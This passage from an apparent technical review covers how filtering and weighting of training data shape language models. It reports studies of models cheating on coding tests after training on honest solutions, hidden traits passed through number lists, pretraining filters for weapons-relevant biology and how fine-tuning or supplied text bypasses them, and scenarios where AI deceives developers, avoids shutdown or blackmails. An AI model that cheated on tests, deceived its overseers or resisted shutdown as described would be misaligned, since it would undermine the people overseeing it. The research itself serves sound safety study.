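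Afterwards, the model cheated more often than before on new exercises of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest solutions made the model cheat less.

Other OpenAI models were also trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. After training without the instruction, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it.

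The researchers think the main cause is the reasoning that precedes each program. In that reasoning, the model mentioned a test in half of the 146 solutions, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and recognised that a test was wrong in 20%. In one solution, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that the expected results were wrong, considered writing a workaround, and then wrote a correct function. The filter checked only the final program, but fine-tuning trains the model on every token, and in most of the published examples the reasoning is longer than the program.

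One reader suggested that the effect depends on how often the model already cheats. A model that rarely cheats may mostly learn to think about the tests, while one that often cheats already thinks about them and may mostly learn from the honest endings. This would fit the fall in GPT-4.1's cheating rate.

The instruction may also have left a statistical trace in the solutions that a human reader would not notice. Such traces normally affect a model only if it has the same starting weights as the model that produced them, so they can't fully explain an effect that also appeared in other models. They may still have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

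Readers raised several objections:

- **Missed cheats.** A language model labelled the solutions, so some cheats may have remained. The researchers replied that they had read many of the solutions themselves and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.
- **A biased choice of exercises.** Filtering might remove the exercises where cheating comes naturally. In those that remain, talking about cheating without doing it may be the closest the model comes to it. The researchers replied that choosing from ten attempts had let them keep an honest solution for many exercises with high cheating rates. They agreed to consider a further test with solutions that don't mention the tests.
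- **An unfair comparison.** The researchers reported that honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest ones with it. One reader pointed out that nobody trying to create a cheating model would leave the instruction in. Its presence also makes the second condition a form of inoculation prompting, so the comparison makes the honest solutions look more harmful than they otherwise would.
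- **No test of the programs alone.** If reasoning causes the effect, training on the programs without it should remove most of the increase. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable experiment.

Readers also disagreed on what the result shows about learning in general. The researchers interpreted it as evidence that training reinforces the reasons for an action as well as the action. A narrower reading is that the model learned to write more about tests because its examples discussed them. The experiment does not show that training reinforces thinking that never appears in the text.

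The researchers do not believe this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today, but their result shows that perfect labels for final answers are not enough to prevent cheating.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

A stricter filter could have found the reasoning about tests, but in *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from examples that have no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published the latest version of their work in *Nature* in 2026, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through semantically unrelated data*. In their main experiment, the researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a second copy of the original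 model, the *student*, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls much more often than before the fine-tuning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset. In the wolf version, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect depended heavily on how the student was trained. The training used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on its rank. The wolf preference reached 50.4% at rank 32 but only 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. With no system prompt in the test,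 the wolf preference fell to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning fragile. But Cloud, Le and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose that service's methods, so outside researchers cannot tell whether the same limits apply there.

The teacher and student generally need to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction. This makes the teacher talk about cats and also changes which numbers it picks, in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers by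 learning the same shift, which then affects its answers about animals too. In a different model, the same direction would represent something else.

To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, and the student then learned almost nothing about the trait. Adding the direction without the prompt transmitted the trait. The explanation also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. For four animals, adding the direction never produced the preference, and none of those preferences passed to the student.

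In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the numbers carry meaning. For example, a model that loves cats might choose more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a signal that depends on meaning, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. In their experiments, students learned a matching direction only when the researchers had added one to the teacher's activations, not when they had used a prompt. The two groups mostly studied different models, and the mechanism remains unsettled.

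The filter in these experiments worked as intended, since the student saw only numbers. But a filter controls only what is visible in the examples, and they can teach more than that. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the examples destroys the hidden signal, and using a teacher from another model family would usually prevent the transfer. Neither precaution replaces a check for visible cheating. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini's cheats influenced Qwen and Llama models that didn't share its starting weights, because the cheating was in the text itself.

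## Removing and repeating documents in pretraining

By the time developers filter fine-tuning examples, the model has usually been trained on hundreds of millions of documents. It learns most of its facts in pretraining, so developers who never want it to learn something can leave the relevant text out of the pretraining data. They can also add or repeat text to encourage particular behaviour.

### Weights in next-token prediction

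Pretraining uses the same next-token loss as supervised fine-tuning, but applies it to whole documents. If document $d$ has weight $w_d$ and its token number $t$ has weight $m_{d,t}$, training minimises

$$-\sum_d w_d \sum_t m_{d,t}\,\ln \pi_\theta(x_{d,t} \mid x_{d,<t})$$

Deleting or repeating a document changes $w_d$. *Masking* a token sets $m_{d,t}$ to 0, so the token still serves as context but the model isn't trained to produce it. Developers also weight whole sources by setting *mixture weights*, the shares of training given to sources such as web pages, code and encyclopedias. If a 10-billion-token encyclopedia gets 4% of a 500-billion-token training run, each article appears twice on average.

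The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each continuation matches its weighted frequency in the data. Suppose 30 documents continue an opening one way and 70 another way. A perfect learner gives the first continuation a probability of 30%. If the developer triples the weight of those 30 documents, the probability rises to $90/160$, or about 56%. As with the robot's oversampled rescues, the weights change what even a perfect learner learns.

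The relative weights of unrelated documents matter much less, as do those of states with separate table entries. Doubling the weight of cooking articles does not change the right prediction in a virology paper, but deleting every virology paper removes the data the model would learn that prediction from.

### Removing a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether deleting documents could keep a model ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They used a harmless stand-in, the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. Their filter works in stages:

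1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics to make a blocklist.
2. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two blocklisted terms, which is about 92% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

According to EleutherAI's summary of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, the filter checked over 400 million documents against about 6,000 blocklisted terms. The classifier processes so few of these documents that it needs less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

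The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered each way and on the unfiltered data, using 550 billion tokens for each model.

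The researchers first had to make the WMDP-Bio test stricter, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. In one stricter version, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. They scored above chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

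The filtered models were also hard to retrain. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge.

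This protection is limited because the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker could easily run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text may be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores.

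In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that the effects of filtering could be reversed relatively easily in models trained on protein sequences, so the durability reported in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to other kinds of model.

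Commercial practice can be much less targeted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves harm-specific detection for future training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes them difficult to compare.

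### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one sentence is a problem. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention *E. coli* and salmonella once. But short passages can teach a model a lot. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens to try to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while preserving a related subject. One version masked the loss on the medical tokens, and the other also replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

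To compare precision, they trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which each filter had removed varying amounts. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. Its advantage was also large in bigger models. They calculated that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

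The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. It was also harder to undo than RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining. Compared with RMU, fine-tuning the largest models back to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

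The main extra work is running the classifier, which has to label every token. The researchers first used the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model to label a sample of text, then trained a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model to reproduce those labels. By a rough calculation, running a classifier of this size over the whole corpus adds a few percent to the computing needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and proportionally less for a larger one. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* avoids most of this extra computing, but it can't pick out a single sentence.

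Labeling mistakes weakened the filter considerably. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities. Even perfect labels would identify only text about medicine. Other text may still teach the model something unwanted, as with the number lists that passed on a liking for owls.

Filtering for quality may follow the opposite trend. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that removing low-quality text mattered less as compute increased. A large model can apparently tolerate poor text, but it cannot easily work out medical facts it has never read.

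### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Text about AI may influence how a model behaves when a prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data from which they had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The other two models learned from ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens and described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues call this *upsampling*, although they added new documents instead of repeating existing ones.

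The blocklist removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data. To keep the total at 500 billion tokens, the researchers repeated some of the remaining documents, so the average weight of the text they kept rose by about 10%.

They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

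| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the acceptable action. Adding stories about badly behaved AI brought the model to about chance on the matched scenarios and made no difference on the others. The evidence that stories about good behaviour help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that stories about bad behaviour do harm. Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

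All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. When both were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training.

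Adding the documents late in training gave most of the benefit. In one version, the researchers added a final billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as much synthetic text throughout pretraining.

Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added the documents throughout, and to 47% when they added them late. They trained each model only once, so some of this difference may be chance.

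Repeating documents may add little. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) placed a 219-million-token safety corpus at the end of pretraining and compared one pass through it with repeating it up to 500 million tokens. One pass produced most of the effect on how well the model kept refusing harmful requests after DPO.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Larger tests have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

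On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, stories about good and bad behaviour mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as a model trained on neither. This suggests that training on the subject mattered more than how the AI in the stories behaved. When the models acted as agents in tests, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

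In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning could outweigh midtraining. They asked models to choose ships for trading runs. Before fine-tuning, each model read 190 million tokens about either dispatchers who followed a charter of rules or dispatchers who maximised profit. The fine-tuning examples covered only situations where both principles led to the same choice. The charter version of a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time in tests where the principles conflicted.

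When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples were then replaced with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a smaller model, training on text about the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

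Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported better results in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a test where a model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training persisted through reinforcement learning.

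These findings may not conflict, because the Anthropic documents explain a whole character and the reasons behind it, while OpenAI tested only short fictional scenarios. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that documents about a model's intended values could determine which values it learned from identical fine-tuning data. Such documents seem to guide a model when later training doesn't settle its motives, but Baines and colleagues' results suggest that they protect it only weakly against later examples that contradict them.

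### When toxic text makes a model easier to clean up

If a model has read about bad behaviour, later training may have an easier time suppressing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make this argument about toxic language. A network represents many concepts as directions in its internal activations. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers measure the *entanglement* of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other:

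$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, politics, suppressing toxicity also disrupts what the model writes about politics. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it.

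They then trained language models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. To reduce toxicity afterwards, they used DPO or *steering*, which shifts some of the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. A higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

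| Pretraining data | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
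| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without DPO or steering, toxic data made the model worse. With DPO or weak steering, toxic data made the final model less toxic on both tests, at almost the same prediction loss. In the last two rows, where stronger steering raised the loss to about the same level, the toxic data helped on ToxiGen but not on Real Toxicity Prompts. With steering, the benefit peaked at around 10% toxic text.

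The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. With only 200 prompts, chance could explain this gap.

These results support keeping toxic language in the pretraining data when the developer will suppress toxic output later and can keep the suppression in place. If the developer publishes the weights, a user can run the model without the steering, and a model trained on 4chan is then more toxic than one trained without it.

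Other researchers found that models trained on data filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate. This is a weaker argument against removing specialist knowledge than against removing examples of bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a bad *propensity*, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, to avoid it. Precise facts come from a small set of documents, and a model that has never read them has nothing to suppress. This hypothesis would explain both the other researchers' results and why filtering kept O'Brien and colleagues' models ignorant of biology.

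Rathi and Radford's results fit this distinction. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that the token removal model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This would not work for toxicity, because insults often use common words.

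### Comparison with reward-based post-training

Most of the filtering experiments compare deletion with methods for erasing knowledge, not with training on a reward. The closest comparisons use DPO, which optimises a reward implied by people's preferences without training a separate reward model.

Filtering can remove facts that appear in recognisable documents, but it removes them for every user. That is a problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A reward can instead favour helping defenders and refusing attackers, when the prompt shows which is which. But the model still has the knowledge, and the reward can only score answers the model produces during training.

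How durable the change is also depends on its target. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards against retraining within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the team's filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps. The effects of pretraining data on propensities look much less durable. In OpenAI's experiment, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour in the less familiar tests more than the midtraining documents did. Deletion also has limits. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, and fine-tuning it on safe images alone raised the rate to 25.3%.

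Both approaches have side effects. DPO raised the clean 1-billion-parameter model's prediction loss from 2.60 to 2.71 and barely reduced its toxicity. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training slightly increased misaligned choices in the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety examples that dealt mainly with misuse rather than deception or power-seeking. In *Deep Ignorance*, deleting documents did not measurably harm general ability, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

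## When a change of emphasis amounts to a change of reward

Some changes of emphasis are exactly equivalent to a change of reward. In the grid with the ±100 gamble, devoting 17.5% of a risky step's updates to replaying the loss had the same effect as raising the loss from 100 points to 152.5. Other changes, such as giving extra weight to a state with its own table entry, do not affect the final result. A useful test is whether the designer could have got the same result by writing a different reward.

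### Multiplying the weight or the reward

In the plain policy-gradient rule, the weight $w$ on an attempt multiplies its reward $r$. So if the weights are fixed and the model learns from its own attempts, training maximises the average of $wr$ instead of the average of $r$.

This stops being true when the algorithm compares rewards with a baseline $b$, as most do. The update is then proportional to $w(r-b)$, and the reward that would produce it at a weight of 1 is

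$$r' = b + w\,(r - b)$$

Suppose an attempt earns 0.3 points when the average is 0.5. Doubling its weight changes the push from −0.2 to −0.4, so the attempt becomes less probable faster. Doubling its reward to 0.6 instead changes the push to +0.1 if the average stays the same, so the attempt becomes more probable. A reward of 0.1 matches the doubled weight while the average is 0.5, but the matching reward falls to −0.1 once the average reaches 0.7, so a designer would have to keep changing the reward as the model improved.

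GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards. Multiplying every reward on one problem by ten changes nothing, because the spread grows tenfold too, but giving the problem a weight of ten makes its contribution to the update ten times as large.

The formula for $r'$ also limits what emphasis can do to a successful hack. If the weight is zero or more, $r'$ stays on the same side of the average as $r$. Reducing the weight on the hack weakens its reinforcement, and a weight of zero makes it equivalent to an average attempt, but no such weight makes it worse than average. A penalty, by contrast, can make the hack's reward as low as the developer likes. Apart from a common scaling of the updates, screening has the same effect as giving a flagged hack the average reward of the unflagged attempts, which is close to the maximum if most of those attempts are correct.

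### Filtering as a reward of 0 or 1

It also matters whether the model learns from its own attempts or from a fixed dataset. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives an example with two levers. The right lever always earns a point, and the left one does half the time. Suppose the starting policy pulls both equally often, and the designer trains it to imitate only the successful pulls. Two-thirds of those are pulls of the right lever, so the policy learns to pull right two-thirds of the time, and more training on the same data won't raise that share.

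If the designer instead repeatedly collects new pulls from the latest trained policy, applies the same filter and trains again, the share rises to four-fifths, then eight-ninths, and approaches 1. Only this repeated sampling leads to the policy with the highest reward.

To explain the gap, Qin and Springenberg write the expected reward $J$ in terms of the fixed data. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ be the probability of response $\tau$ under the policy that produced the data, $p(\tau)$ its probability under the policy in training, and $R(\tau)$ its reward. Then

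$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Since $x \ge 1 + \ln x$ for every positive $x$,

$$J \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau)\,\ln p(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}$$

If $R$ is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the expectation on the right is, up to scale, the objective of supervised fine-tuning on the filtered data. Filtering therefore acts as a reward, and fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

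The bound is exact at the start of training and loosens as the policy moves away from the data. In the lever example, the expected reward and the bound both equal 0.75 at the start. When the policy pulls right two-thirds of the time, the expected reward is 0.83 and the bound is 0.79. When it pulls right 99% of the time, the expected reward is 0.995, but the bound is only 0.11. Maximising the bound therefore keeps the policy away from the best solution.

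Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each example by $q(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. Once the policy pulls right two-thirds of the time, right pulls get a weight of 4/3 and left pulls a weight of 2/3. This moves the target to four-fifths, as new data would. The weights can become extreme, so the method caps or smooths them. A language model trained this way scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and did better than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

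Imitation also implies a reward for each token, and *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that this reward is badly shaped. Imitation has the same expected update as letting the model sample its own tokens and giving it a reward of $1/\pi$ for the demonstrated token, where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, and 0 for any other. A demonstrated token with a probability of 1% therefore gets a reward of 100, while one at 50% gets 2. The paper proposes multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which makes the reward 1 for every demonstrated token. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that this helps in some reasoning domains but is unstable in other tasks.

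### Weighting problems by success rate

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study problems whose answers are either right or wrong. They show that several popular algorithms maximise the average of some increasing function $h(p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving a problem. The weights that an algorithm gives to attempts determine $h$:

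| Algorithm | Effective weight on a problem | Function maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $1$ | $p$ |
| Rejection sampling, which imitates the model's correct answers | about $1/p$ | about $\ln p$ |
| GRPO | about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | about $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |

Each weight is the slope of the function beside it. Rejection sampling averages the updates from a problem's correct answers, so a problem with one correct answer counts as much as a problem with ten, and each correct answer to a hard problem gets more weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when a correct answer earns 1 point.

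Suppose a model solves three problems 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and has the capacity to improve on only one of them. The possible gains are:

| Improvement | Gain in $p$ | Gain in $\ln p$ | Gain in $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| From 50% to 65% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| From 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The best choice is the middle problem under the plain policy gradient, the hardest under rejection sampling, and the easiest under GRPO, even though the stated reward is the same in all three cases.

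A designer could turn the plain policy gradient into the logarithmic version by giving $1/p$ points for a correct answer, or 10, 2 and 1.1 points here. This reward would have to fall as the model improved. The model would also average exactly 1 point on every problem throughout training, so its average reward would no longer show whether it was learning.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any other function to plain $p$. If the model can solve every problem, all these functions have the same best policy, which is to answer everything correctly, and the choice affects only how training reaches that policy.

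### Same average, different training

Two methods can have the same objective on average and still work differently in practice. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, point out that a developer can give a problem a weight of $1/p$ either by multiplying its updates or by sampling more attempts at it. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that its first eight attempts will all fail, and a multiplier then has no correct answer to act on. With 32 attempts, that chance falls to about 3%.

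Their algorithms give hard problems more attempts, either by estimating $p$ from earlier results or by sampling until enough correct answers appear. One version splits the weight between the number of attempts and the multiplier, making each proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$. Training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total sampling budget.

*Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) also uses sampling instead of a multiplier. The model generates its training attempts with an example in the prompt, which on average has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a measure of reasoning quality. Multiplying the reward directly would make it too variable to be practical.

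*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) trains a model both to solve problems and to critique solutions, but the training data contain unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. Raising the reward for the rarer kind helped somewhat. Filtering the data to balance the two kinds worked better in a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B.

However, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that training on a filtered subset of responses no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, even if the current model wrote them all.

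Qin and Springenberg's bound connects the objectives of filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two can still leave a model in different internal states. The study tracked the activations associated with flattery and with getting stuck in repetition. Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the activation directions in which a behaviour appeared. Reward optimisation mostly kept those directions and changed how often the model entered the relevant states or how strongly they affected its output. The "reweighting" in the title refers to this internal change, not to weights on training examples. The study compares two kinds of training, so it does not isolate the effect of emphasis.

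### Networks that can fit everything

Large networks can often fit every training example, so weighting the examples may have no lasting effect on them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights mattered a lot early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs.

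Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times. With the usual loss and long enough training, a simple classifier puts its boundary midway between the nearest examples of the two classes, and copies don't change where those examples are. If the examples lie on a line, with the nearest cat at 2 and the nearest dog at 6, the boundary ends up at 4 whatever the weights. But if the dog at 6 is deleted and the next one is at 10, the boundary moves to 6. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions, while reducing their weight did not.

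*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains these findings theoretically. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training. It proves that, with squared error, linear models and very wide networks that fit every example end up almost the same as they would without weights, as long as no weight shrinks to zero. Regularisation, which discourages large parameters, makes a difference only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

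Using a different loss can restore the effect of weighting in classifiers. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to losses such as cross-entropy, which fall exponentially as a network becomes more confident. With a loss that falls more slowly, the weights kept their influence, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

Weights can change how soon a model learns something even when they don't change the end result. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, and its improvement was balanced by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training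 with and without weights ends at the same solution.

The objection is strongest when a model trains repeatedly on a small, consistent dataset. Many developers stop training long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton's text classifier took more than 100 passes to settle under extreme weights, but developers usually train such models for only three or four. In other cases, no model can fit all the data. A value estimate can't match both outcomes of a gamble, and a language model can't assign 100% probability to each of two continuations of the same text.

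Recent results show that loss weights still matter in pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for each token of mathematics. Doubling the weight of mathematics in the loss, with the same data, raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Each setting had only one run, so the small gain on MMLU may be chance.

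### Sorting the cases

The effect of a weight depends on what competes with the weighted data and whether the model can fit it all:

| What the weights favour | Examples | Matching change of reward | When the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some chance outcomes of an action | Biased replay | Different rewards for the outcomes, with an adjustment for the states they lead to | Even when each state has its own table entry |
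| Some states, problems or levels | Interest functions, choice of levels | Sometimes a larger reward there, though not under GRPO | When the model can't get everything right, training stops early or the other data are ambiguous |
| Some attempts at the same problem | Screening, filtered fine-tuning | A reward closer to the average or further from it | When it changes which attempts training reinforces |
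| Some documents | Pretraining filters | Usually none, because there is no stated reward | When documents disagree, or when deletion removes the only source of a fact |

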